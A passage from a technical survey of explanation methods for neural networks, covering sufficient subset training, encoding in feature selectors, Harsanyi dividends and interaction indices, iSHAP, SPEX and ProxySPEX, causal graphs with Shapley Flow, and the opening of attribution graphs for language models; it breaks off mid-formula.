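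The robust test is also fairly easy to pass, because a picture whose pixels move by at most 0.12 is still recognisable. The tables lack an obvious control, which is how often the label survives when no pixels are fixed at all. Some further tests on MNIST suggest that the fixed pixels contribute little. Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained a network with each kind of masking and tested its subsets with all three:

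| Masking in training | Average size | Attack | Random changes | All other pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1.42% (11 pixels) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 11.8% |
| Probabilistic | 0.65% (5 pixels) | 98.9% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Baseline | 23.69% (186 pixels) | 98.9% | 98.4% | 96.5% |

The random changes here were small, like those of the attack. When the other pixels were set to zero instead, subsets of 5 or 11 pixels kept the label about as often as guessing among ten digits would. On CIFAR-10, when the replacement values could come from the whole brightness range, subsets with about half the pixels kept the label in only 16% of cases, even though the network had trained with this masking.

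### Results on text

For text, Bassan, Eliav and Gur used the language model BERT on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task in SNLI is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. All figures are percentages:

| Method | IMDB, size | IMDB, label kept with mask token | IMDB, label kept with random words | SNLI, size | SNLI, label kept with mask token | SNLI, label kept with random words |
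|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1 | 39.6 | 89.1 | 10.0 | 40.2 | 35.2 |
| SIS | 22.6 | 97.9 | 89.0 | 12.7 | 49.3 | 44.8 |
| SST, trained with mask token | 29.0 | 98.1 | 75.7 | 39.0 | 95.9 | 44.8 |
| SST, trained with random words | 49.7 | 77.7 | 95.7 | 53.7 | 93.1 | 95.4 |

SST took about a thousandth of a second per text, compared with 15 to 95 seconds for anchors and SIS, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. On IMDB with the mask token, SIS was nearly as faithful as SST and selected smaller subsets. Its faithfulness of 49.3% on SNLI is puzzling, but perhaps its score threshold was set too low to guarantee the label.

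SST's explanations on SNLI are more faithful but much longer. For two sentences with 20 words in total, a subset would contain 8 to 11 words.

### Answers hidden in the selection

A selector can also learn to signal the answer through its choice of features, which is called *encoding*. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on MNIST to select a single pixel, and its predictor then recognised the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, but the selector sees the whole image, so it can recognise the digit and pick a pixel whose position stands for it. The predictor learns this code during training, which makes the subset predictive without explaining anything.

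Encoding can result from the training objective itself. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, joint training with a size penalty reaches its optimum with subsets of at most one feature.

They also showed that joint training can drop a feature that determines which others matter. For example, a blood test for heart damage might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of death. A selector can use the blood test to choose the right image, then leave the test out. The choice of image still reveals the test result to the predictor, but the user never sees that the test determined which image was more informative. In synthetic data with such a feature, L2X and INVASE selected it for only 24% to 62% of the inputs.

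To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model, EVAL-X, on inputs in which each feature is masked by a coin flip. The pattern of masks contains no information about the label, so EVAL-X can't learn a code. When EVAL-X predicted labels from the single pixels that L2X selected, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%. For INVASE, it fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random masks, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. REAL-X also always selected the deciding feature in the synthetic data.

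Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X came first with an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for the next best method. The ranking shows that REAL-X's selections made medical sense to the radiologists, but not that the network used those regions as a doctor would.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a precise definition. An explanation encodes if, once the values of the selected features are known, the fact that the method selected them still says something about the label. In one of their examples, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fair coin flips. The label copies $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c=1$, and $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c=0$. The selector shows $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second. If it shows $a=1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. But someone who only knows that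 $a=1$, and not why they were shown it, should say

$$\tfrac12\cdot 0.9+\tfrac12\cdot 0.5=0.7.$$

The difference comes from $c$, which the selection reveals without showing it.

Puli and colleagues proved that two common tests, ROAR and FRESH, give this misleading explanation their best possible score. EVAL-X does better, because only explanations without encoding can reach its best score. But if each explanation may contain only one feature, no explanation reaches that score in this example, and EVAL-X scores the misleading one higher than an explanation that always shows $c$. Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, ranks every explanation without encoding above every explanation with it.

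### Whether sufficient subset training prevents encoding

In SST, too, the same network learns to choose the subset and to predict from the masked input, and the loss doesn't prevent it from encoding its prediction in the choice of subset. With baseline masking on MNIST, the network could reserve a region of the image for each digit and select one or two bright pixels there. It could learn to return that digit whenever the input contains only those pixels on a black background. The subset would be baseline-sufficient, and accuracy wouldn't suffer because complete digits never look like this.

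The published figures suggest that training didn't produce such a code, though this is an inference, not a direct test result. The network trained with baseline masking kept 186 pixels, far more than a code would need. The subsets of 5 and 11 pixels look more suspicious, but they come from tests in which the rest of the digit remained visible, so the network could recognise it without a code. When the other pixels were set to zero, the network couldn't recognise the digit from these subsets. A code that works only against the slightly altered image is still possible, but the network more likely recognised the digit from the pixels outside the subset.

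A sufficient subset may have little to do with relevance. When Bassan, Eliav and Gur reduced the weight of the size penalty almost to zero on MNIST, the subsets settled at half the pixels. They think the network's random starting values had selected an arbitrary half, which was already enough for the prediction.

The evidence for text is less clear. The SNLI subsets are much too large for a one-word code, but the pattern of masked words could still contain some information about the label. That would help explain why subsets trained with the mask token keep the label in 96% of cases when the other words are masked, but in only 45% when they are replaced with random words. Another possible explanation is that random words mislead the network.

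EVAL-X or STRIPE-X could test SST subsets directly. Training the network on random masks, as REAL-X does, would prevent it from learning a code. But Bassan, Eliav and Gur designed SST partly to avoid random masking, so this fix may conflict with their aim of training on well-chosen subsets.

### Later models

Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, applied the method to networks that predict the next step in a business process, such as a loan application. They used four event logs from banking and IT support, and tested whether a subset was sufficient by drawing the other features uniformly at random. Depending on the log and the size penalty, 41% to 81% of the subsets the networks named were sufficient. Anchors for ordinary networks were sufficient in 2% to 16% of cases, with searches that took longer than ten minutes counted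 as failures. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to as much as 79.9% on one log but fell from 75.5% to about 72% on another.

Part of the self-explaining network's advantage over anchors may come from the test, which uses uniform random values, while the anchor search normally uses a different perturbation distribution. The network also always keeps the position of each event fixed, while anchors have to select it. Even so, on every log at least 19% of the network's subsets failed, so users can't assume that a subset is sufficient just because the model was trained to produce one.

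Self-explaining graph networks have related problems. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues found in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) that these networks' explanations can be less informative than minimal robust subsets. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) examines how the scores change when a network is given its own explanation as input.

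Recent work trains language models to describe their decisions in words. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much each input word influences a prediction and uses the results to build training examples. It restricts every explanation to one word, which keeps the task simple but excludes combinations such as "not bad".

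*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead trains a model to predict whether removing part of the input would change its output, and what the new output would be. Anyone can check a prediction by removing that part and rerunning the model. If the model could reliably predict the effect of removing "not", "bad" and both together, its predictions could reveal an interaction between the two words.

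*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trains small language models to find minimal sufficient subsets. The models can query the label of any input or whether a given subset is sufficient. An exact program grades the final answer against the full list of correct subsets. But the labels come from an outside rule, so a correct answer explains that rule and not the language model's own predictions.

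## Scores for groups of features

Giving a score to each group of features shows how much each combination raises or lowers the output. A sufficient subset shows only which features are together enough to produce the output, and a flat list of importance scores gives amounts and directions only for single features.

### The Harsanyi dividend

The economist John Harsanyi defined such a number in the 1950s for groups of players in a game. The *Harsanyi dividend* of a group is what it adds beyond all its smaller groups. With $v(S)$ again the change in output when the features in $S$ take their actual values and the rest stay at the baseline, the dividend is

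$$m(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L).$$

The dividend of a single feature is $v(i)$, and the dividend of a pair is the interaction $I$ defined earlier, $v(ij)-v(i)-v(j)$. At the input (1,1) with the baseline (0,0), AND has a dividend of 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair, while OR has 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair. The dividends therefore distinguish the two models, even though their Shapley values are the same.

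Adding up the dividends of all groups inside $S$ gives back $v(S)$, so the full list loses no information about the masked inputs. By the rule of Hiabu and colleagues, the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

The lists for AND and OR become identical only in this last step.

### Averaging over the other features

A dividend measures what a group adds when all other features are at the baseline, and the group may add a different amount when they aren't. For example, the bank lends to anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a high income and low debts. Income and debts together add 1 when the applicant has no guarantor, but nothing when there is one, because the guarantor is already enough to get the loan. An *interaction index* combines such cases into one number per group.

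The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both average a group's interaction over all sets of other features that might already be present. They differ in the weights. The Shapley version gives every size of set the same total weight, while the Banzhaf version gives every single set the same weight, so with many features it mostly reflects inputs with about half of them present. Faithfulness-based indices start from a different aim. They limit the size of the groups, often to pairs, and choose the scores whose sums best predict the model's output on masked inputs. The table applies all three to an applicant with a guarantor, a high income and low debts:

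| Group | Dividend | Shapley index | Banzhaf index | Best fit with at most pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {guarantor} | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| {income}, {debts}, each | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {guarantor, income}, {guarantor, debts}, each | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| {income, debts} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all three | −1 | −1 | −1 | none |

The dividends are the easiest scores to read here. Each of the two ways to get the loan has a dividend of 1, and the dividend of −1 corrects for counting the loan twice when both apply. The other columns spread this correction over the smaller groups, so guarantor and income together get a negative score although their dividend is 0.

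In the first two rows, the Shapley scores of the single features sum to 1, the actual change in output, but the Banzhaf scores sum to 5/4. However, when two features are merged into one, the merged feature's Banzhaf score is the sum of their separate scores, a property that Patel and colleagues use as an axiom. If the bank replaced income and debts with a single "good finances" feature, its Banzhaf score would be 1/2, the sum of the two separate scores of 1/4. Its Shapley value would also be 1/2, but the two separate Shapley values sum to only 1/3.

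The scores in the last column, with a constant of −1/8, predict each of the eight possible outputs to within 1/8. $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that the scores reproduce, is 0.93 with pairs and 0.73 with single features only.

A pair's score is also the same in both directions, so it can hide that one feature's influence depends on the other but not the reverse. *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". "Surprisingly" has no influence on the model when "worst" is present, but "worst" keeps its influence when "surprisingly" is present. Their method gives each pair two scores, one per direction. Readers can also get this information from the dividends by combining the pair's score with those of the single words.

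### Too many groups

With 20 features there are 1,048,575 non-empty groups. Keeping only pairs still leaves 190 scores, or 499,500 for a text of 1,000 words. A limit on group size can also remove the part that matters. In the three-feature XOR of Aghilar and colleagues, all dividends for single features and pairs are zero if the replacement values come from fair coin flips.

A short explanation therefore requires some other way to choose the groups, such as putting every feature in exactly one group or searching for the few groups with large scores.

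### Dividing the features into interacting parts

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, take the first approach. Their method, iSHAP, looks for the partition $\Pi$ of the features that minimises

$$\Bigl(f(x)-\sum_{S\in\Pi}v(S)\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{S\in\Pi}\frac{|S|(|S|-1)}{2},$$

where $f(x)$ is measured from the baseline output. The first term is the error from treating the groups as additive, and the second charges $\lambda$ for every pair of features that share a group. For AND at (1,1), two separate features give a sum of 0 instead of 1, so the squared error is 1. One joint group has no error but costs $\lambda$, so iSHAP joins the features if $\lambda$ is below 1. It then gives each group a Shapley value, with whole groups as the players, and reports how far the group's joint effect differs from the sum of its members' separate effects.

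Twenty features can be partitioned in about 52 trillion ways, so iSHAP first reduces the number of partitions to consider. For each pair of features, it measures their interaction with random sets of other features present and uses a t-test to check whether the average interaction differs from zero. Two features can share a group only if a chain of significant interactions connects them. The exact version then checks every remaining partition. The greedy version starts with each feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger improves the objective most.

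Xu and colleagues apply iSHAP to a random forest that predicts whether hospitalised Covid-19 patients survive. For one patient, SHAP gave hypertension a score of +7.1 percentage points, as if it had improved the patient's chance of survival. NSHAP, an earlier method that scores every subset, took 30 minutes to produce 2,516 scores, including +7.8 for age and hypertension together and −9.0 for age, hypertension, diabetes and race together. iSHAP took less than a second and returned six groups. One group combines the patient's age of 55 with hypertension and diabetes. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these illnesses lower predicted survival less at 55 than in the mostly older patients in the data.

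Another experiment tested whether the scores could predict the model's output for new inputs that mix the features of two people. On a credit dataset, iSHAP reached an $R^2$ of 0.9, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for SHAP, LIME and NSHAP. The exact version of iSHAP handled up to 32 features within an hour, and the greedy version handled hundreds.

The objective can miss interactions, however, because errors may cancel. In the loan example, the separate values are 1 for the guarantor and 0 each for income and debts. They sum to 1, which equals the output, so the best partition consists of three single features and doesn't group income with debts. The t-test can also miss interactions that cancel. In XOR of three features with an all-zero baseline, a pair's interaction is −2 without the third feature and +2 with it. If both cases are equally likely, the average is zero and the test doesn't detect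 the interaction. iSHAP also puts each feature in only one group, so it can't show that "not" modifies both "bad" and "funny".

### SPEX, a search by designed masks

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, drop the partition and assume instead that the interactions are *sparse*, meaning that only a few groups have large scores. Write $f(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are visible. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, represents it as

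$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

Each group $T$ has a *Fourier coefficient* $F(T)$, which counts as positive when an even number of the group's features are visible and as negative when the number is odd. Simple formulas convert these coefficients into dividends, Shapley values or any of the interaction indices. Kang and colleagues search for the Fourier coefficients rather than the dividends, because small errors in the outputs can cause large errors in the dividends but only small ones in the coefficients.

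SPEX fixes all its masks before it runs the model. The search then has four steps:

1. A random code defines 256 masks. A standard transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and every Fourier coefficient ends up in exactly one of them. If few groups matter, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. To find out which group that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the masks with a fixed selection of features switched from visible to hidden or back. This reverses the sign of $F(T)$ if the selection contains an odd number of features from $T$. Several selections produce a series of signs, the group's signature.
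3. A decoder works out the group from the signature.
4. SPEX uses three random codes in total. Once it has found a coefficient, it subtracts it from the sums of all three, which may leave another coefficient on its own. It repeats this until it finds no more.

For example, if eight features are numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, each of three selections can contain the features with a 1 in one particular digit. Feature 5 is 101, so only the first and third selections reverse its sign. But the pair of features 1 (001) and 4 (100) has the same signature. SPEX therefore uses more selections, taken from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. Small groups then have distinct signatures, and the decoder can recover a group even if other coefficients have corrupted some of the signs. In the experiments, recovery was guaranteed if the group's size plus the number of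 wrong signs was at most five.

For about 1,000 to 2,000 features, SPEX uses 55 selections as well as the original masks, so it needs $3\times256\times56=43{,}008$ runs of the model. For 37 to 92 features, it needs 27,648. That is a lot of runs for one explanation, but far fewer than the $2^{1000}$ possible masks for 1,000 features.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage) and on HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles). The features were words in the first two and sentences in the third. They used the small language model DistilBERT for the reviews and Llama 3.2 3B for the questions, and measured $R^2$ on 10,000 new random masks per input:

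| Data | Features | SPEX | Best flat list | Best method that scores all small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
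| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

For short inputs, scoring every pair or triple works about as well as SPEX, but SPEX still works when there are too many groups to list. On the longest inputs of each dataset, its $R^2$ is 0.07 to 0.12 higher than that of the best flat list. SHAP does far worse than the lists in the table, with an $R^2$ of −17 on the longest reviews. However, its scores are meant to sum to the full prediction, not to predict outputs for random masks. These masks also hide about half the words, so a high $R^2$ mostly shows a good fit to badly damaged text.

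Human annotators marked the sentences in HotpotQA needed for each answer, and the groups that SPEX found contained more of these sentences than the groups found by rival methods. This is weaker evidence about interactions than it appears, because *SPEX* measures the share of marked sentences in each group, and a group containing only one marked sentence gets full credit. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) likewise objects that the annotations were a flat set of sentences, which doesn't match the interactions in SPEX's output.

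A modified trolley problem gave a more direct check. The correct answer is not to pull the lever, because the trolley is heading away from the five people, and the last sentence adds that pulling it may strain the reader, who hasn't stretched yet. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in only 11.8% of runs. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence and a large score to the group "you haven't yet". This is surprising because the sentence supports the correct answer, but accuracy rose to 20.8% when Kang and colleagues deleted it.

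### ProxySPEX and boosted trees

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large language model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by assuming that important interactions are also *hierarchical*, meaning that if a group has a large coefficient, so do the smaller groups within it. On film reviews and image captions, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

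ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains *gradient boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the outputs. If a tree splits on "never" and then, within one branch, on "fails", the two words may interact. ProxySPEX then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. On the reviews and captions, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the fit of the full set.

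The four test datasets were film reviews and DROP with 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photos with 60 to 85 words and image patches. ProxySPEX matched the $R^2$ of SPEX with about a tenth as many runs, and its $R^2$ was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of the LASSO, a linear method that gives each feature one score. ProxySPEX was only about three times faster than SPEX on the reviews and five times faster on the photos, because training the trees also takes time.

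Butler and colleagues also treated 96 attention heads in a Llama model as features and used the interaction scores to decide which heads to remove. The resulting models answered more test questions correctly than models pruned with the LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random selections of heads.

The measured hierarchy partly comes from the Fourier representation. An AND of three features has a single non-zero dividend, but its eight Fourier coefficients, including the one for the empty group, all have the same size. It therefore looks perfectly hierarchical although no smaller group has any effect. Boosted trees do poorly when the Fourier coefficients lack a hierarchy, as in a simulation with ten random groups of five features and no coefficients for smaller groups. Anchors have the same problem with the "both or neither" model.

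*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with ProxySHAP, which also fits trees but computes the scores from them faster, so the trees can be deeper. Because the trees only approximate the model, ProxySHAP can also estimate the interactions in the remaining error and add them to the scores. On 54 datasets, it came closer to the true scores than the previous best methods, ProxySPEX for small numbers of runs and KernelSHAP-IQ for large numbers, and it handled thousands of features.

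The correction doesn't always help, because its sampling noise can grow like $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of runs, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the largest group size. For triples among 100 features, $n^{k-1}$ is 10,000, so the correction needs far more than 10,000 runs. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, so for long texts the scores describe the trees, which may differ from the language model.

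### When interactions are not sparse

Several experiments support sparsity. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that most interactions in language models were close to zero and only a small fraction were large. But many tiny scores can add up to more than a few large ones, so it is better to test how well the large ones alone reproduce the model's outputs. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) sets up such a test on 1,000 ImageNet photos, keeping only the 100 strongest interactions. This test is lenient because it varies only ten parts of each image and computes the interactions with a method designed to make them sparse.

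On reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX kept 82 coefficients on average and reached an $R^2$ of 0.71. That is high for so few coefficients, but the unexplained 29% of the variance may come from many small interactions or from large ones that the search missed. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the interactions aren't sparse.

A majority vote is a simple example of a model that isn't sparse. Suppose again that a model says "yes" if at least 11 of 20 features are in favour, and all 20 are. With a baseline of 20 votes against, 431,910 groups have a non-zero dividend. The full group's dividend is −92,378, although all the dividends sum to 1. Fourier coefficients do only slightly better. Single features give an $R^2$ of 0.64, and adding all 190 pairs raises it only to 0.66. The number of votes, by contrast, is a sum with no interactions, so whether a model is sparse can depend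 on which output the method explains.

The number of non-zero scores also depends on the kind of group score. A model that computes an OR of 20 features has 1,048,575 non-zero dividends, each 1 or −1. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses separate scores for AND and OR interactions, and with these the same model has only one non-zero score.

### Group scores compared with anchors

Group scores can show whether the features in a subset interact, which the subset alone doesn't show. Of the two earlier logits, the pair's dividend is 0 for $0.6a+0.6b-1$ and 5 for $3a+3b+5ab-1$. The dividend's sign shows whether the features reinforce each other or overlap, and its size shows by how much. Xu and colleagues add that methods like anchors can't explain models that predict a number, but Camburu and colleagues applied sufficient subsets to ratings by allowing a small tolerance.

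An anchor, on the other hand, shows when the prediction will hold. Someone who reads that {"not", "bad"} gives a positive label with a precision of 95% can apply the rule to another review, at least if it resembles the perturbed texts. A score of +2 for the same pair applies only to one review and its masked versions. Even for those, to find out whether the label would stay the same without certain words, the reader must add the baseline output to the dividends of every group that is still complete and compare the total with the threshold. This is easy for the loan model, which has three non-zero dividends, but hardly anyone could do it for the 200 coefficients of a ProxySPEX explanation.

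## What a causal graph can and cannot show

A causal graph, the other alternative that Lyu and colleagues recommend, can show whether one feature affects the prediction directly or only by changing another feature, which a list of group scores doesn't show. But the graph's arrows don't show how the causes of a variable combine, so they don't show the interaction.

### Structural causal models

An arrow in a causal graph stands for a direct effect, which can occur even if all the other variables in the graph stay fixed. A *structural causal model* combines the graph with a list of *structural equations*, each of which computes one variable from the variables with arrows into it. Most models also include a random term in each equation for influences the graph leaves out.

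Take the bank again, and an applicant without a guarantor. Let $x=1$ stand for a high income, $m=1$ for low debts and $y=1$ for a loan. To keep the example small, suppose that people with high incomes always pay off their debts and other people never do. The equations are

$$m := x,\qquad y := x\land m,$$

where the sign := means that the right side determines the left side and not the other way round. The graph has three arrows: $x\to m$, $x\to y$ and $m\to y$.

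An *intervention* sets a variable by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. If a relative pays off the debts of someone with a low income, $m:=1$ replaces $m:=x$, the income stays low, and the bank still refuses. By contrast, a clerk who merely observes low debts can infer a high income, because only high earners have low debts in this model.

Income affects the loan directly and also through debts, which *mediate* the second effect. Interventions can separate the two. Start with an applicant who has a high income, low debts and a loan:

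- For the direct effect, the income falls but someone keeps the debts low.
- For the indirect effect, the income stays high but the debts rise to where they would be with a low income.
- For the total effect, the income falls and the debts follow.

The applicant loses the loan in each case, so all three effects are 1. The direct and indirect effects add up to twice the total effect because the bank requires both conditions.

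### Three things a graph can describe

Correct causal graphs of the same loan decision can differ because they can describe different things. One kind shows how the inputs affect each other in the world, where a higher income leads to lower debts, so it has an arrow from income to debts. Another kind shows the steps of the model's computation. It has no such arrow, because the model receives income and debts as separate numbers, and changing the income entered doesn't change the debts entered.

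A third kind of graph describes the intermediate concepts that designers require a model to use. The model might first predict a named property such as "sound finances" and then base its decision on that property. Such a graph can describe the model correctly but misrepresent cause and effect in the world. For example, a model may predict low debts from a high income, although some people earn well because they had no debts and could afford lengthy training.

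If the bank's model ignores the income column, the graph of its computation has no arrow from income to the decision. Income still affects the decision in the world, because it affects the applicant's debts, which the model uses. An auditor checking whether the model uses income needs the graph of the computation, but an applicant considering a better-paid job needs the graph of the world.

### The same arrows for AND, OR and a sum

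The bank could change its rule without changing the graph. The table gives the three effects of income under four rules, again starting from $x=m=1$. Each effect is the output at the start minus the output after the intervention:

| Equation for $y$ | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect | Direct + indirect − total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
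| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The direct effect is $f(11)-f(01)$, the indirect effect is $f(11)-f(10)$ and the total effect is $f(11)-f(00)$. The last column is therefore the interaction $I$. The equations or these interventions are enough to calculate it, but the graph alone is not, because all four rules have the same arrows.

Many other rules fit the same graph. With yes-or-no variables, ten rules depend on both of two inputs. The number rises to 218 for three inputs and 64,594 for four.

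The arrows also show order, since effects come after causes, and mediation. Missing arrows are even more informative. If there were no arrow from income to the loan, losing the income would not affect the loan as long as the applicant's debts were kept low. If the random terms are independent, two variables are independent when neither affects the other, even indirectly, and they share no cause.

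Intermediate variables can also rule out some ways the causes might combine. Suppose income and debts affect the loan only through a yes-or-no variable, "sound finances", while the guarantor affects it directly. Then the bank can't be lending whenever any two of the three conditions hold, because that rule depends on whether neither, one or both of the financial conditions hold, and a yes-or-no variable can't distinguish three cases. But the graph doesn't show whether sound finances require both a high income and low debts or just one of them.

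Adding the equations would complete the explanation, and this is easy for a rule as short as the bank's. But for a neural network, the equation may be the network itself, which is what the user wanted explained. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) likewise notes that each node of a causal graph could be a black box. Two methods therefore put numbers on the arrows instead, one for graphs of the inputs and one for graphs of the model's computation.

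### Shapley Flow

Wang and colleagues wanted to settle how to divide credit when one feature causes another. In their main example, adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects the rain and the sprinkler, which affect how wet the pavement is, but the model doesn't use the season directly. Ordinary Shapley values give the season no credit, although changing the season would change the prediction.

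The smallest case has two features. The model reads only $x_2$, so $f=x_2$, and in the world $x_1$ sets $x_2$, so $x_2:=x_1$. Both features change from a baseline of 0 to 1, and the output rises by 1. There are at least four ways to assign the credit:

| Method | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with separately settable inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1 | 0 |
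| Causal Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley Flow | 1, on the arrow $x_1\to x_2$ | 1, on the arrow from $x_2$ to the output |

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed in 2019, allow only orders of arrival in which causes come before their effects. The feature $x_1$ therefore arrives first and sets the value of $x_2$, so $x_2$ adds nothing when it arrives. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, allow both orders, and whichever feature arrives first gets the credit. Averaging over the two orders makes $x_2$ look half as important as it would if its cause were not in the list.

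Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows in the graph. The two credits of 1 don't count the change twice, because their arrows follow one another on the same path. If the graph is cut anywhere between the root causes and the output, the credits on the cut arrows must sum to the change in output. Wang and colleagues also require each arrow to have the same credit for every cut that crosses it. They proved that these requirements, together with versions of the Shapley conditions on linearity and features without effect, determine the credits uniquely.

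To calculate each arrow's credit, the method treats every arrow as a channel that at first transmits only the baseline value of its source. It then opens the channels one at a time, following each path to the output before starting the next. Whenever the output changes, the method credits that change to every arrow on the path just completed. An arrow's final credit is its average credit over all orders in which the method can take the outgoing arrows.

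The cuts also help explain a dispute about how to replace missing values. Ordinary Shapley values correspond to a cut just before the model, and asymmetric ones to a cut just after the root causes. Both can be correct, but they differ in which part of the system counts as "the model".

Wang and colleagues point out that the method has to average, because closing one channel at a time would give both arrows zero credit under OR, just as deleting single features did. But averaging makes AND and OR indistinguishable again. In the bank's graph, all three arrows have a credit of 0.5 whether $y$ is the AND, the OR or the average of the two inputs. So even a graph with correct credits on its arrows doesn't show how the inputs interact.

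In tests with linear models, Shapley Flow recovered every variable's direct and indirect effects without error. Ordinary Shapley values recovered only the direct effects, and asymmetric Shapley values recovered neither. Linear models have no interactions, and Shapley Flow was given the causal graph that defined the correct effects, so the tests check only whether the method assigns credit along the right paths.

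Shapley Flow is more informative on health data from 9,932 people, where the model predicts survival. For one participant, a Shapley method that draws replacement values in line with the correlations in the data gave age a score of −0.26, as if it lowered the risk of death. People with this participant's magnesium level tend to be older, so adding the participant's actual age after the magnesium level lowered the predicted risk. Ordinary Shapley values gave age a score of +0.10, and asymmetric Shapley values gave it +0.16. Shapley Flow showed that these two scores differ because age also acts through blood pressure.

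However, someone must supply a correct causal graph. Wang and colleagues based theirs on what they call their limited understanding of the subject, and they describe it as an oversimplification. If $x_2$ actually sets $x_1$ in the two-feature example, the credit of $x_1$ should be 0 instead of 1. Running the model can't reveal the mistake, because the model is the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues correctly point out that ordinary Shapley values also assume a graph, one without any arrows between the inputs, and that their method makes the assumption explicit. But a reader may trust a detailed graph more than a plain list, even if the graph's arrows are guesses.

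### How attribution graphs work

We can graph the model's own computation without knowing what causes what in the world. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method for drawing such graphs for language models. These models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, *attention* moves information between token positions, and a block of artificial neurons then transforms it at each position. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a graph of neurons would be hard to read.

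In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the blocks of neurons. Its units are inactive most of the time and often have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". (The paper calls these units features, but they are parts of the network, not of the input.) Each unit reads the model's internal state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million units, of which 235 are active per token on average.

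Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives the *replacement model*, which on its own is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, it chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt by adding correction terms for the remaining errors and keeping the attention as it was in the original. This model produces exactly the original output, but only for that prompt.

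The *attribution graph* shows how the local replacement model arrives at one output token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active units, the correction terms (called *error nodes*) and the candidate outputs. The number on the arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

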